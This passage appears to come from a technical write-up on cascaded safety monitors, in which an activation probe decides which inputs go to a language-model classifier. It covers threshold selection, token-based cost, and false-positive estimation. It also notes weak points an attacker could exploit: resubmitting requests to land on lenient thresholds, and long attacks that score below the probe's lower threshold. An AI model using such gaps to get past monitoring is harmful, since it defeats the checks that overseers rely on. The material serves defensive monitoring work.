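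To choose the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every validation input to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the inputs, accepting those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step they extend whichever end adds fewer weighted errors per input no longer sent to the language model. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. This procedure gives the lowest error available for each share of inputs sent to the language model. Choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds gives shares in between, but an attacker could then resubmit a request until it gets the more lenient pair.

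Costs should be measured in tokens instead of calls. If 99% of inputs have 1,000 tokens and 1% have a million, the long ones contain 91% of the tokens. A monitor that forwards only a few per cent of its inputs can still spend almost as much as one that forwards everything, if it forwards most of the long ones.

The language model also has to be tested on the inputs the probe passes to it, because these are unusually difficult and the model may wrongly flag a larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. Suppose the probe passes on 5% of harmless inputs and flags none by itself. If the language model wrongly flags 10% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.5%. An estimate based on the model's error rate on ordinary traffic, say 0.3%, would be only 0.015%.

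The language model never sees inputs that score below the probe's lower threshold. If 4% of attacks score below it, the whole system misses at least 4% of attacks, however good the language model is. The lower threshold therefore needs its own length bands and its own insertion test. For the mean-pooled probe in the Gemini study, long attacks scored almost the same as ordinary code, so a threshold low enough to send most of them to the language model would also have sent it most of the ordinary code.
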